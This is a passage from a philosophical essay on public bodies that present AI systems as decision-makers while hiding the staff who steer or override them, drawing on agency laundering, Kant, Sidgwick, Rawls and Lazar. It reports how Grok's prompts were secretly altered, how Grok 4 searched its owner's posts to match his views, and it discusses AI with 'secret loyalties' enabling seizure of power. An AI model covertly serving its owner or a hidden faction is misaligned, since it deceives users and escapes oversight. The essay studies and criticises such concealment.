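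4. In virtue of conditions 2 and 3, the agent obscures the scope of its own causal responsibility with respect to the domain.
5. In virtue of condition 4, the agent fails to account adequately for events in the domain for which it is morally responsible.

Being causally responsible for something means being a key part of the explanation of why it happened. Moral responsibility also requires a relevant duty, a capacity to be responsible and access to the relevant information. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) keep the same five conditions in *The Responsibilities of Agents*. They hold that a morally responsible person owes others an account of her reasons, and that laundering is wrong because it stops people from demanding one. The chair therefore wrongs her colleagues even if the subject deserved to go.

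The Houston Independent School District meets the definition, according to Rubel and colleagues. In 2012 it set out to dismiss its least effective teachers, whom it identified with EVAAS, a proprietary system that estimates a teacher's contribution to pupils' test results. Over the first three years the district removed between 20 and 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. It was responsible for hiring and firing, gave EVAAS a role in both, and defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress.

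But measuring pupils' progress is different from measuring what one teacher added to it. The American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such scores, and that rankings based on them are unstable. The district cited the system's reliability, which obscured its own decision to dismiss people on a poor measure and gave them a faulty explanation of why they had lost their jobs. It also refused to correct individual scores, because changing one would mean paying to rerun the whole district's analysis and might change everyone else's. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court sided with them on due process.

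The case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his COMPAS risk scores, does not meet the definition because the judge still had to justify the sentence. Rubel and colleagues accept that the scores may have influenced the sentence. But the judge gave other reasons, including Loomis's conduct and his record under supervision, and the state's supreme court ruled that judges must support any use of the scores with independent factors.

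This conclusion holds only if the judge was candid. Rubel and colleagues admit that he may have invented his reasons after seeing the score, in which case his explanation would have hidden the influence of COMPAS. Judges could also easily satisfy a rule that they cite other factors by adding a stock paragraph. The judge's account is adequate on paper, but an outsider can't tell whether it was sincere.

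### Honest delegation and mere opacity

A person can delegate a decision without laundering it. In a variation on the university example, the chair expects any fair committee to abolish the subject, but she appoints one because she believes in shared governance. Her colleagues may still underestimate her influence, but the committee is genuine, and she only has to explain why she set it up. A city would also be delegating honestly if it named the official who approved its model's settings and let the results stand.

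Opacity is different from agency laundering. Although COMPAS was a trade secret, Rubel and colleagues found no laundering in the Loomis case, because a person was accountable for the sentence. If a city admitted that nobody fully understood its model but named the director who decided to use it anyway, residents could ask her whether that decision was reasonable. But a city that published its model's code and concealed its staff's role would still be laundering its agency.

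The grant office's 1,500 secret changes meet all five conditions. The city is responsible for the grants and gives the model a large part in awarding them. It advertises the model's consistency, which hides its staff's part in the decisions. When a clerk refuses a resident, the resident receives an explanation of how the model works instead of the clerk's reasons. This is agency laundering even when the clerk changed the result on a factual point, such as a misread payslip. Value laundering can also occur without agency laundering. A director who openly takes responsibility for the fraud threshold but claims that it follows from mathematics has disguised a value choice, even though everyone knows whom to question.

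Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder agency by accident, although they think their definition allows it. The question matters when an office applies a default threshold that it never noticed and nobody consciously chose. The office isn't trying to hide anything, but its applicants are just as unable to get an explanation as if it were.

A public body might also argue that nobody is to blame when a learning system behaves in ways no one could predict. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Rubel and colleagues take no position on whether such gaps exist, but they note that claiming one can be a way of laundering agency. In their example, a company sells a learning toy that knocks over and injures a child. The company may not have been able to foresee that particular movement, but it decided to sell the toy without fully testing it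 around toddlers.

### How xAI steered Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a documented case of people steering an AI that appears to speak for itself. Grok holds no public office, but it answers users of the social network X under its own name, and xAI advertised it as truth-seeking. In February 2025, after Grok had named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation, users discovered that someone had changed its system prompt (the instructions it receives before each conversation) to shield both men. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change.

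On 14 May, Grok began to insert claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into replies about unrelated matters. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions replies about a picture of a dog and a baseball player's performance. In a statement, which IT-Online reproduced, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policies. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, review changes more strictly and introduce round-the-clock monitoring, but it didn't name the person responsible.

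xAI rewrote the prompt again in early July. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it described right-wing violence in America as more deadly. Fortune (2025) reported that the new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

The New York Times tested the effect of such instructions by putting 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt, The Decoder reported. The prompt of 16 May produced a refusal to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, while the July prompt produced an answer that took a position. The newspaper concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right. Because the reporters could swap the prompts, they could trace changes in the answers to a few sentences that xAI's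 staff had written.

Within days of the July rewrite, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed the episode partly on an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison looked for that sentence in the prompts xAI had published since May and found it missing. He attributed the omission to a manual publishing process and recommended an automatic one. Even if the omission was innocent, anyone relying on the published prompts would have missed an instruction xAI itself considered important.

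Willison's *Grok* (2025) reported a different kind of influence the same week. When he asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes a line from the model's visible reasoning that listed alignment with Musk's view as a consideration. The model did no such search when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder, and the official prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk.

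According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company. xAI changed the prompt to stop this. If the explanation is right, the owner's views shaped the answers without anyone ordering it, and a complete archive of prompts would not have revealed their influence.

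Prompts are only one way to steer a model. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using further training or other controls. When someone asked for more openness about such methods, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point."

It is unclear how well xAI has kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts. In October 2025 xAI still listed a public collection of them on its GitHub page, but in April 2026 Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had let the collection lapse by then or he wasn't counting it.

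A planned partnership between xAI and the US government fell apart after Grok's July posts, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. A single deal is weak evidence of how governments treated Grok later.

Grok's users knew that a company controlled it, and xAI admitted that a person had changed the prompt in May. The grant office makes no such admission. Grok's users could also see one another's answers and notice when a question about a dog produced an answer about South Africa, whereas a grant applicant who receives one plausible letter has nothing to compare it with. Even Grok's users might have missed a less clumsy change, such as one that produced slightly more favorable answers about one politician, and only when a user asked about him.

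### Why deference gives more power to whoever steers

The more people defer to a system, the more a person gains by steering it secretly. Suppose someone makes a grant system wrongly refuse 1 percent of applicants. That affects 100 people a year in a city with 10,000 applications, and 50,000 in a country with five million. If a third of those 50,000 appealed, officials would soon see a pattern. But if people trusted the system so much that only one in a thousand appealed, the 50 complaints would look like ordinary mistakes. A good reputation lets the hidden person affect more people and reduces the complaints that might expose him. This is true even if the reputation is deserved, since the system might handle the other 99 percent of cases excellently.

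People who merely ask an AI for advice can give its developer similar power. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that users who treat a model's value-laden advice as neutral information may adopt its values without knowing it. Across a whole population, this would give a few developers an influence over collective outcomes that has no clear precedent. The paper also notes that AI advice can help people who can't afford a professional, so the harm depends on what they would otherwise have relied on. Someone who would have asked a prejudiced relative may be better off with the chatbot. But the prejudices of a million relatives vary, and nobody can change them all at once, as a developer can change a chatbot's values.

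There is some evidence that people take moral judgments from chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, describes groups of users who repeatedly asked for moral verdicts and appeared to accept them without reasoning for themselves. Most of the verdicts were about someone's character. Others were about what people deserved, which is close to what a grant office judges every day. These examples come from the severe end of the study's findings, so they don't show how common the habit is. The transcripts also can't show what users thought after the conversations ended.

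Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, worries about a more extreme possibility. In an interview with Qureshi, she discusses AI systems with "secret loyalties", which would appear to serve a government or the public while really serving one person or a small group. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, civil servants and judges, whoever they secretly served could seize power without that cooperation.

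Her scenario assumes AI that can do most or all human work, and she says she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving now. She acknowledges the objection that almost everyone would lose from such concentration and so has a reason to prevent it. She replies that people may not notice in time, partly because they will increasingly depend on AI for information about what is going on.

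A secret loyalty in the model would be harder to deal with than the grant office's hidden staff. The city knows about the staff and could disclose them at any time. If the model served someone at the supplier, the city would be deceived along with its residents, and even publishing everything the city knew would not expose the problem.

### The reply that every institution has values built in

A defender of the city could answer that no office has ever been neutral. Human fraud investigators also balance wrongful accusations against missed frauds, usually without knowing what ratio they accept. Newspapers have owners with opinions. Caputo himself notes that some scholars call scientific advice to governments a kind of values laundering, because advisers can present political judgments as science. If the objection is that AI systems contain human values, it applies to every court and ministry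 in history.

This reply is correct about neutrality. It is also supported by the fact that the office can look up and publish a model's threshold, which it can't do with the instincts of twenty investigators. The model would make it easier for a city to hold an honest debate about wrongful accusations, if it wanted one.

But the grant office isn't holding that debate. Residents can't object to a four-to-one rate they have never heard of, and knowing that other institutions also have values doesn't tell them who chose this one or whether that person was entitled to. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* discusses Pettit's test for legitimate government, which is whether people can regard a decision that goes against them as just tough luck. A woman whom the office wrongly accused might see it that way if her council had debated the threshold and she could vote for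 a different one next year, but she could hardly do so after learning that a supplier's default had put her among the 280.

A single setting is also applied more uniformly than human judgment, which weakens the comparison with human institutions. Twenty investigators with different instincts will treat similar claims differently. This is unfair, but it gives an applicant some chance of meeting one who doubts the accusation, and it lets colleagues argue about where to draw the line. If the office replaces them with one threshold, it treats applicants more consistently, but a mistaken value judgment then affects every applicant.

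## Whether concealing the decision-maker can be justified

### Lying, misleading and keeping silent

A public body can hide the people behind its AI by lying about them, by misleading the public or by keeping silent. On the usual definition, someone lies when she states what she believes to be false in order to make others believe it. The grant office tells residents on its website that an AI system decides every application. This is a lie, because the head of the office knows that staff change 1,500 results a year.

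Misleading people means leading them to a false belief without stating it. Suppose the city's lawyers delete that sentence from the website, and the office names its system Ada and gives it a kindly portrait. Each letter opens with "Your application went to Ada, our AI caseworker." This is true, since the model processes every file before any clerk sees it, but most readers will conclude that Ada made the decision.

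The office could also withhold the information. A letter that reads "The Hardship Grant Office has refused your application" mentions neither the system nor the staff. People expect offices to employ people, so the letter doesn't lead anyone to believe something false. But if the city had spent a year advertising Ada, the same letter would leave uncorrected a false belief that the city had created. So whether silence about staff deceives people depends on what the city has already told them about the AI.

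Many people consider lying worse than misleading, partly because a misled person draws the conclusion herself and could have asked another question. A resident could write to the office and ask whether anyone ever changes Ada's decisions, and the office would then have to admit that someone does, lie or refuse to answer. That gives a suspicious resident some protection, but Ada's name and portrait make the question seem unnecessary, so few people will ask it. For a woman who didn't appeal because she thought a machine had treated everyone alike, it makes little difference whether the city lied to her or misled her.

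### Shallow and deep secrets

It also matters whether people know that a secret exists. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a government secret shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are denying them information and can make some estimate of what it is. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that outsiders have no chance to learn about it, check it or influence it. He took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied them to dealings between private parties. For example, an employee can ask what happened at a closed meeting her boss held about her performance only if she knows the meeting took place.

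The public knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, but not what they say, so their discussions are a shallow secret. Pozen uses the example to show that officials can deliberate candidly as long as what they say stays private, even if outsiders know that they meet. A city that wants its caseworkers to argue freely about difficult files can likewise keep the arguments private without hiding that the caseworkers exist.

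A secret's depth is a matter of degree. Pozen judges it by how many people know that officials are hiding something, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how early they learn it.

| What affects depth | The grant office now | A change that would make the secret shallower |
|---|---|---|
| How many people know | The staff and the head of the office | The whole council knows |
| What sorts of people know | Colleagues with the same employer and the same reasons to keep quiet | The city's auditor and lawyers know too |
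| How much outsiders know | Residents have no idea that staff change results | The city publishes the number of changes |
| When they learn it | Never | The city tells people before applications open |

The clerks' role was a deep secret, although the city might object that everyone knows offices have staff. Pozen admits that almost any secret looks shallow if described generally enough, and he suggests asking whether people had real notice of it. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was keeping military plans from them, but that hardly prepared them for the news that it had carried out radiation experiments on human subjects. A few clerks in a grant office are much less surprising, and residents would have assumed they were there, but the city removed that notice with its lie that an AI decided everything.

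### What a public body owes the people it governs

The main argument against an AI front has two premises.

1. A public body owes the people subject to its power the means to know who exercises that power and to challenge it.
2. An AI front works only while people lack those means.
3. So a public body that runs an AI front wrongs those people, even if its decisions are good.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defends a version of the first premise. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. He evaluates governing power by asking what people use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to use it. Good results answer only the first question.

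His *publicity requirement* concerns the other two questions. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that the people who govern them follow proper procedures and have the right to govern. To do this, they need to know how decisions come about and who makes them.

Lazar gives several reasons against exercising power in secret. People can't enforce limits on power if they can't tell when someone exceeds them. Secrecy also damages equality between citizens, because a social relation consists partly of how the people in it understand it. If you can't tell whether others are treating you as an equal, he argues, you are not in an equal relation with them. He also compares authorising a government to giving consent. Consent is doubtful when people don't know what they are agreeing to, and they can't withdraw it if they don't know that someone is still relying on it.

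Lazar illustrates the link between authority and publicity with a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. He can't prove that he was appointed, and you can't check. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give him authority over you and failed. The grant office's clerks are in a similar position, except that the constable is standing in front of you and you can argue with him.

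Lazar wants an audit trail showing that a particular agent made a decision, that another body authorised the agent to make it, and so on back to the public. He also wants explanations to show what each human contributed to the outcome. The publicity requirement doesn't oblige a city to explain the mathematics of its model. The grant office could provide much of what Lazar wants with a list of job titles, a copy of the staff's instructions and a log of changed results, but it doesn't want to.

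He thinks the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community. So an applicant whom a secret clerk correctly refused may have no complaint of her own, but all the residents do, including those who will never need a grant, because they have a right to decide who exercises power over them and how. It also follows that the city doesn't have to attach a personal explanation to all 10,000 letters, as long as it can explain how the office works and account for a particular decision if someone with good reason asks.

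The second premise is easier to attack. A defender of the city could say that applicants can challenge a decision without knowing who made it, as long as they have an appeal form. If an appeals board reopened the file and corrected mistakes, many applicants would get what they wanted. But an applicant who believes a machine refused her will argue that it misread her payslip. She won't think to argue that the clerk is her former husband's sister or went beyond instructions. An appeal gives her the full means of challenge only if it reveals who decided and why, and an office that revealed this would no longer be running an AI front.

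### Accuracy and secrecy about methods

A common objection to demands for explanation is that accuracy matters more. Most patients would prefer an effective drug that nobody can explain to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has features that government often lacks. Researchers can test a drug in trials, and patients have reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. A city can't run a trial to find out whether a pensioner should wait behind a family, and it has an interest in spending less. He adds that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator.

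Another objection is that people would cheat if they knew how a system worked. Lazar accepts that this can justify some secrecy, but says officials can then explain themselves to the public's representatives in a secure setting, as the armed forces should do with military uses of AI. The grant office could show its fraud threshold to a council committee in a closed session. It would be harder to justify hiding from residents that it employs caseworkers, since knowing this wouldn't help anyone forge a payslip.

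### Kant's test and two announcements

Immanuel Kant proposed a simpler test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he wrote, if its maxim (the policy on which someone acts) is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the test hypothetical because the official need only ask whether the policy could survive publication, without actually publishing it.

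If the city announced that staff may change the AI's decisions, some residents would complain, and others would start adding notes to their applications in the hope that a person might read them. But staff could go on changing results, so the policy would still work.

Suppose the city announced, "Staff may change the AI's decisions, and we will tell you that they never do." Nobody who heard this would believe the later assurance. The city needs people to believe it, so the announcement would make the policy fail, even if residents felt no anger about being deceived.

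A third policy falls between these two: "We will not tell you whether staff change the AI's decisions." This policy would also pass Kant's test on this reading. Residents would know that the city was withholding the answer, which makes it a shallow secret, and they could press the council for an answer or vote against it. The policy would still fail the publicity requirement, because residents couldn't find out who was deciding. Kant's test is the less demanding of the two, so failing it counts more heavily against the lie.

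The result depends on how one describes the policy. A tax office can announce that it carries out surprise inspections, though announcing their dates would defeat the purpose. Pozen, following the political scientist Dennis Thompson, calls this "second-order" publicity, in which the public knows and can debate the rules under which officials keep particular things secret. The city probably couldn't justify its lie in the same way, by announcing that it sometimes tells residents untruths for their own good. Surprise inspections only require that shopkeepers not know the date, but the lie requires residents to believe a particular false statement, and a general warning would make them doubt it along with everything else on the website.

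A policy can pass Kant's publicity test and still be unjust. Kant recognised that a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. A strong enough mayor could announce that nobody who had criticised him would receive a grant, and still enforce the policy. *Perpetual Peace* also contains an affirmative formula, under which maxims are acceptable if they *need* publicity to succeed. *Publicity (I)* (2009), a blog post on Kant's political philosophy, criticises Axel Gosseries for omitting this formula from his article on publicity for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The formula applies well to a right of appeal, since nobody can use one that the city keeps secret.

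### Noble lies and secret morality

Some philosophers have defended deceiving the public. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes telling the citizens of an ideal city that they all grew inside the earth, which makes them siblings, and that the god who formed them mixed gold into the rulers, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. He hopes this story, often called the noble lie, will make them care for the city and one another. Falsely telling people that an AI decides every grant might also keep the peace, because they would have no reason to suspect a local clerk of favouring a cousin.

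Plato restricts such lies to rulers, as a city restricts dangerous drugs to doctors. His rulers spend decades in training and own no private property, and he believes they know what is good. His defence therefore depends heavily on who is telling the lie, so a city that relies on recently hired caseworkers can't use it.

Henry Sidgwick offered a defence that needs no such rulers in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Secrecy can affect how much happiness an act produces, so it can affect whether the act is right. Suppose a clerk approves aid for a family whose income is one euro over the limit on the coldest night of the year. If nobody learns of it, the family stays warm and nothing else changes. If everyone learns of it, hundreds of people just over the limit apply, and the office runs out of money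 for those below the limit. On Sidgwick's view, her act could be right only because she keeps it secret.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) recount in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* that Sidgwick divided society into "enlightened utilitarians", who could live by refined rules with exceptions, and everyone else. He saw that his doctrine would be dangerous if it became popular, since people would make exceptions in their own favour. He concluded that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret. Philosophers call this kind of view *esoteric morality*.

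In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. They also think this esoteric morality helps to explain how someone can accept consequentialism while disapproving of some of its implications. Disapproving of secret exceptions is a useful habit because most of them do harm. The habit would persist even in the rare case where an exception does good, so feeling that a hidden panel is wrong would not prove that it is.

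This is a powerful argument, and anyone who relies on a strong feeling against deception has to answer it. The defender can add that if the office makes better decisions while its staff stay hidden, ending the secrecy will leave some families without money they should have received, and so without heating in winter. Those families might reasonably ask what they gained from knowing who refused them.

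Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, assess whether an esoteric morality could help with a problem in climate ethics. One person's emissions may make no difference to the harm, so a theory that judges each act by its effects seems to give no reason to object to them.

A defender of the grant office doesn't have to accept the whole doctrine of esoteric morality. *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, by the philosopher Michael Cholbi, defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give sufficient reason for some people not to believe it and rely on it. The city is asking residents to hold a false belief about who reads their files, which may seem a smaller imposition than asking them to hold a false moral theory. But applicants act on that belief when they decide what to write on the form and whether to appeal, while few of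 them will ever act on a moral theory.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances, according to *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker's reply to their paper. They defend secrecy in exceptional cases, so a city that relied on their defence would have to show that its office is an exception.

### Government House and public rules

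Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the usual name for a British colonial governor's residence. The phrase suggests an elite that knows the true reasons for its policies and manages a population that doesn't. Williams's charge would still apply if the policies were good for the people governed. In the grant office, the clerks know why they refused an application, while the applicant receives a story that keeps her from asking why.

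Specialists often know things that the people they serve don't, but this differs from concealing who makes the decisions. Even if a surgeon doesn't explain every stitch, her patient knows that there is a surgeon, can ask questions and can request the records. The patient is less informed than the surgeon without being treated as someone to manage.

John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People choosing principles for their society should choose ones that would still work if everyone knew them and knew that everyone else did. He similarly described institutions as systems of public rules, in which each person knows what the rules demand of her and of others. In the grant office, the rule that staff may replace any result applies to all 10,000 applications, but the residents have never heard of it. They therefore can't propose a better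 rule or tell whether a clerk has broken this one.

A consequentialist can answer that Rawls assumes what he needs to prove. If moral rules exist to produce good results, they need to be public only when publicity helps, whereas secret rules make no sense if moral rules are terms that people can hold one another to. The two sides disagree about what morality is for, and an example seems unlikely to settle that. Rawls's view is still especially plausible for governments. A rich woman who secretly pays her neighbour's heating bill claims to act only on her own behalf, but a city government claims to act in its residents' name and with their money, so they have reason to ask what it is doing.

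In practice, endorsing useful deception also makes a person harder to believe. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer came to recommend giving about 10 percent of one's income to charity, much less than his utilitarianism seems to demand. Caplan suspects that Singer conceals his real view because it would put people off, and he cites the paper on secrecy as support. Singer may have sincere reasons for the lower figure, but he has defended esoteric morality in print, so he will find it hard to convince a suspicious reader. Similarly, if city officials had defended hidden panels in principle, residents would have little reason to believe them when they denied that one existed.

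### A hidden panel that nobody discovers

In the hypothetical case most favourable to concealment, five experienced caseworkers secretly decide the grant office's hardest files, and the letters go out in the AI's name. The panel gets 200 more cases right each year than any arrangement the city could disclose, and nobody ever discovers the concealment.

| View | Verdict on the panel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
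| Plato | Acceptable only if its members are fit to rule | Lying for the public good requires knowledge of the good |
| Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer | Right, if nothing else does more good | It has the best consequences, and secrecy is part of the reason |
| Kant | Wrong | The city could not announce the deception and still carry it out |
| Williams | Objectionable | It divides people into those who know and those whom they manage |
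| Rawls | Unjust | It operates under a rule that the public does not know |
| Lazar | Illegitimate, though perhaps permissible overall | Good results do not give the panel a right to decide |

Lazar accepts that a good enough end could make undemocratic means permissible if nothing less objectionable would achieve something comparable. The panel meets that condition by stipulation. Even so, he thinks such a case would leave a "moral residue", meaning that the people responsible would still have wronged someone and would have something to answer for.

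Much depends on why openness would make the results worse. If applicants would bribe or threaten the caseworkers, the city could reveal the panel and withhold only the names. Shame is a better reason for hiding the panel itself. Some applicants might tell a machine about a gambling debt that they would never mention to a person. If they learned that five people read the hardest files, they would leave the debt out, and the panel would make worse decisions.

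That would explain the 200 cases, but it also means that the city obtains them by deception. The applicants don't want to confide in a stranger, and the city gets them to do so by telling them that there is no stranger. The better results depend on overriding the choice they would make if they knew the facts. An applicant who never finds out isn't embarrassed, but she is still wronged, just as she would be if a flatmate secretly read her diary.

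The defender might say that residents would agree to the panel if they understood its benefits. Pozen points out that an official who believes this about a deep secret can't have much evidence for it, since testing public opinion would require revealing some of the secret. Suppose the city held a vote anyway on whether it may sometimes conceal who makes its decisions. If residents voted yes and the panel still did just as well, the city would have found an equally good arrangement that was disclosed, so the case would no longer be the one described. If the vote ruined the results, the panel's success would have depended on trust that residents withdrew once they were asked about it.

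Taken as described, the case does not refute the consequentialist. The remaining objection to the panel is that residents don't govern themselves. Lazar imagines a man who bases every decision on his horoscope and, by luck, does very well. He is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The residents are in his position; they receive good grants but are mistaken about where the grants come from. Some people will consider that a small loss compared with the benefit to 200 families, and many more would if the panel were saving lives instead of improving grants. The argument from publicity establishes that the panel wrongs the residents, but it leaves open whether a great enough benefit could justify the wrong.

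But no official can know that she is in this case. Suppose each of the five members has a 1 percent chance each year of revealing the panel, independently of the others. The chance that the secret comes out within ten years is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and on average the secret lasts about 20 years. Over those 20 years, the panel would get some 4,000 more cases right. If 1,000 eligible residents a year were too disgusted to apply after the scandal, the city would lose more than it had gained in just over four years. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a small risk of discovery can cancel a steady benefit.

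The risk of a leak may also be higher than one would expect with so few insiders. Pozen argues that deep secrets can encourage leaks, because an insider who objects has almost nobody to complain to except the press. His example is Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program.

It would be just as hard to know that the panel was doing better than any disclosed alternative. The figure of 200 would have to come from the panel or from the few people who know about it, and they hear no outside criticism. In Pozen's example, a public health agency discovers a new virus and considers saying nothing for a while to avoid a panic. The agency may be the best judge of how the virus spreads, but it has no special expertise in weighing panic against people's chance to take precautions. Similarly, five caseworkers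 may be excellent at reading files but have no better claim than anyone else to decide whether pensioners should wait behind families.

An official who rightly believes her panel is the rare exception will have much the same evidence as one who wrongly believes it. If both follow Sidgwick, both will hide their panels, and nobody outside will be able to correct the one who is wrong. This gives consequentialists, too, a reason to support a firm rule against hidden panels.

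### Whether the usual standards apply to algorithms

A defender might instead argue that we should not judge an AI by standards designed for human rulers. Philosophers call rule by algorithms *algocracy*. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that relying on algorithms for public decisions can threaten the legitimacy of those decisions, especially when people can't understand how the algorithms reach their results.

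In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because an opaque government goes on to violate its obligations to the public and the public's rights against it. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant way, so the familiar standards apply to them with less force. Anyone who believes that algocracy is illegitimate therefore needs to find a new basis for that belief.

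Even if the argument holds for a real algocracy, it doesn't help the grant office with its 1,500 changed results, because clerks decided those cases. The city would be applying an exemption for algorithms to decisions made by people. A clerk can have a duty to give reasons, to declare a conflict of interest and to treat like cases alike. If opacity is objectionable when it leads to violations of such duties, as Volkov holds, then it is objectionable here.

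The other 8,500 results are a harder case because the model decided them. Still, people chose the model, connected it to the budget and wrote the sentence that favours households with children. They had duties when they did so, and they kept those duties when they delegated the remaining work. Perhaps software itself owes nobody an explanation, but that argument would apply in full only if no human steered the system, which is not the case at the grant office.

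If the argument is right, public bodies have a new motive to set up AI fronts. If letting an algorithm decide exempts an office from some standards of legitimacy, the office has a reason to claim that an algorithm decided. As the standards for algorithms become more lenient, it becomes more important to check that an algorithm really is making the decisions.

### Legitimacy and public acceptance

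The city could instead cite surveys. If 90 percent of residents say that they trust Ada and think it right for her to award the grants, the city could argue that nobody else is entitled to object.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, warn against this step. They distinguish descriptive legitimacy, which an institution has when the public believes its power is justified, from normative legitimacy, which it has when its power is actually justified. Social scientists, following Max Weber, often study descriptive legitimacy. But a person who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate means that the police aren't entitled to use it, and she could be right even if most people disagreed with her.

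Public belief can still be a rough guide when people know what an institution is doing. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt expect belief and reality to diverge particularly often for automated decision systems, because people stop questioning services they use every day and tend to regard automated decisions as objective, and because companies often keep how their systems work secret.

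An AI front adds a simpler problem, which is that the 90 percent approve of a system that doesn't exist, one in which Ada decides. Nobody has asked them about five caseworkers, so their answers can't count as acceptance of the caseworkers, let alone as authorisation. If a survey after full disclosure found that residents didn't mind, that would be useful evidence about what they would accept in future, but it wouldn't show that they had agreed to the years of concealment.

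The city has one more reply, which is stronger than citing the survey. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that someone using an already legitimate power doesn't need new permission to use it. The residents elected the council, the council lawfully created the grant office, and the office lawfully hired its clerks. Perhaps the clerks therefore have all the authority they need, and the secrecy is only discourteous.

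Whether the concealment can be justified depends on what the council authorised. If it voted for a scheme in which clerks award the grants, the clerks have some claim to be doing their jobs, although residents still can't hold them to account. If it voted for an AI to decide, because the head of the office said that one would, nobody with the authority to give the clerks this power did so. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that when automation changes who holds power or what kind of power they hold, the new power relation needs its own justification. Here, automation has supposedly removed the clerks from the decision, but they can overrule the AI, and no public rule describes that power.

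Stone and Mittelstadt argue that surveys of acceptance are useful because institutions need public support to keep operating. A fall in support can push them to reform, as campaigns against sweatshops did with Nike and Apple. But the public can put this pressure only on people it can see. If residents turned against the grant office's decisions, they would blame Ada, and the city could replace her with a new model while the same five people kept deciding the hardest files.

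## Keeping overseers anonymous for their protection

The head of the grant office may have a practical reason for hiding her staff. If residents know that a particular clerk can change Ada's decisions, one of them might offer her money, and a man she refused might wait for her outside her home. A landlord whose tenants owe him rent could press her to approve their grants. Nobody can bribe or pressure software in these ways, and Albania's government made a similar point when it promised that nobody could bribe Diella.

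Applicants could also exploit what they know about the review. If they learn that clerks read every claim above €900, many will claim €890 to avoid review.

### What each danger gives a city reason to hide

A city can conceal that humans take part in its decisions, who those humans are, or how they decide. The grant office conceals all three, but many public bodies conceal only one or two.

| What the public doesn't know | Danger that supports concealing it | Example |
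|---|---|---|
| That humans take part | None, except in a very small office | The grant office |
| Who they are | Bribes, threats and lobbying | Courts with anonymous judges |
| How they decide | Gaming of the review rules | Tax offices that don't say what triggers an audit |

The city has a reason to withhold caseworkers' names, because bribes, threats and lobbying have to reach a particular person. Telling residents that "caseworkers review some decisions" doesn't identify anyone. But if only two people work in the hardship grants office, admitting that staff change results reveals who they are. The city could avoid this by pooling the work with neighbouring towns.

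Withholding clerks' names gives the office only limited protection against bribery and pressure. A corrupt clerk can still get an applicant's number from the file, call her and offer to sell her an approval. The mayor can find out who the clerks are and pressure them, and their anonymity makes it harder for anyone else to notice.

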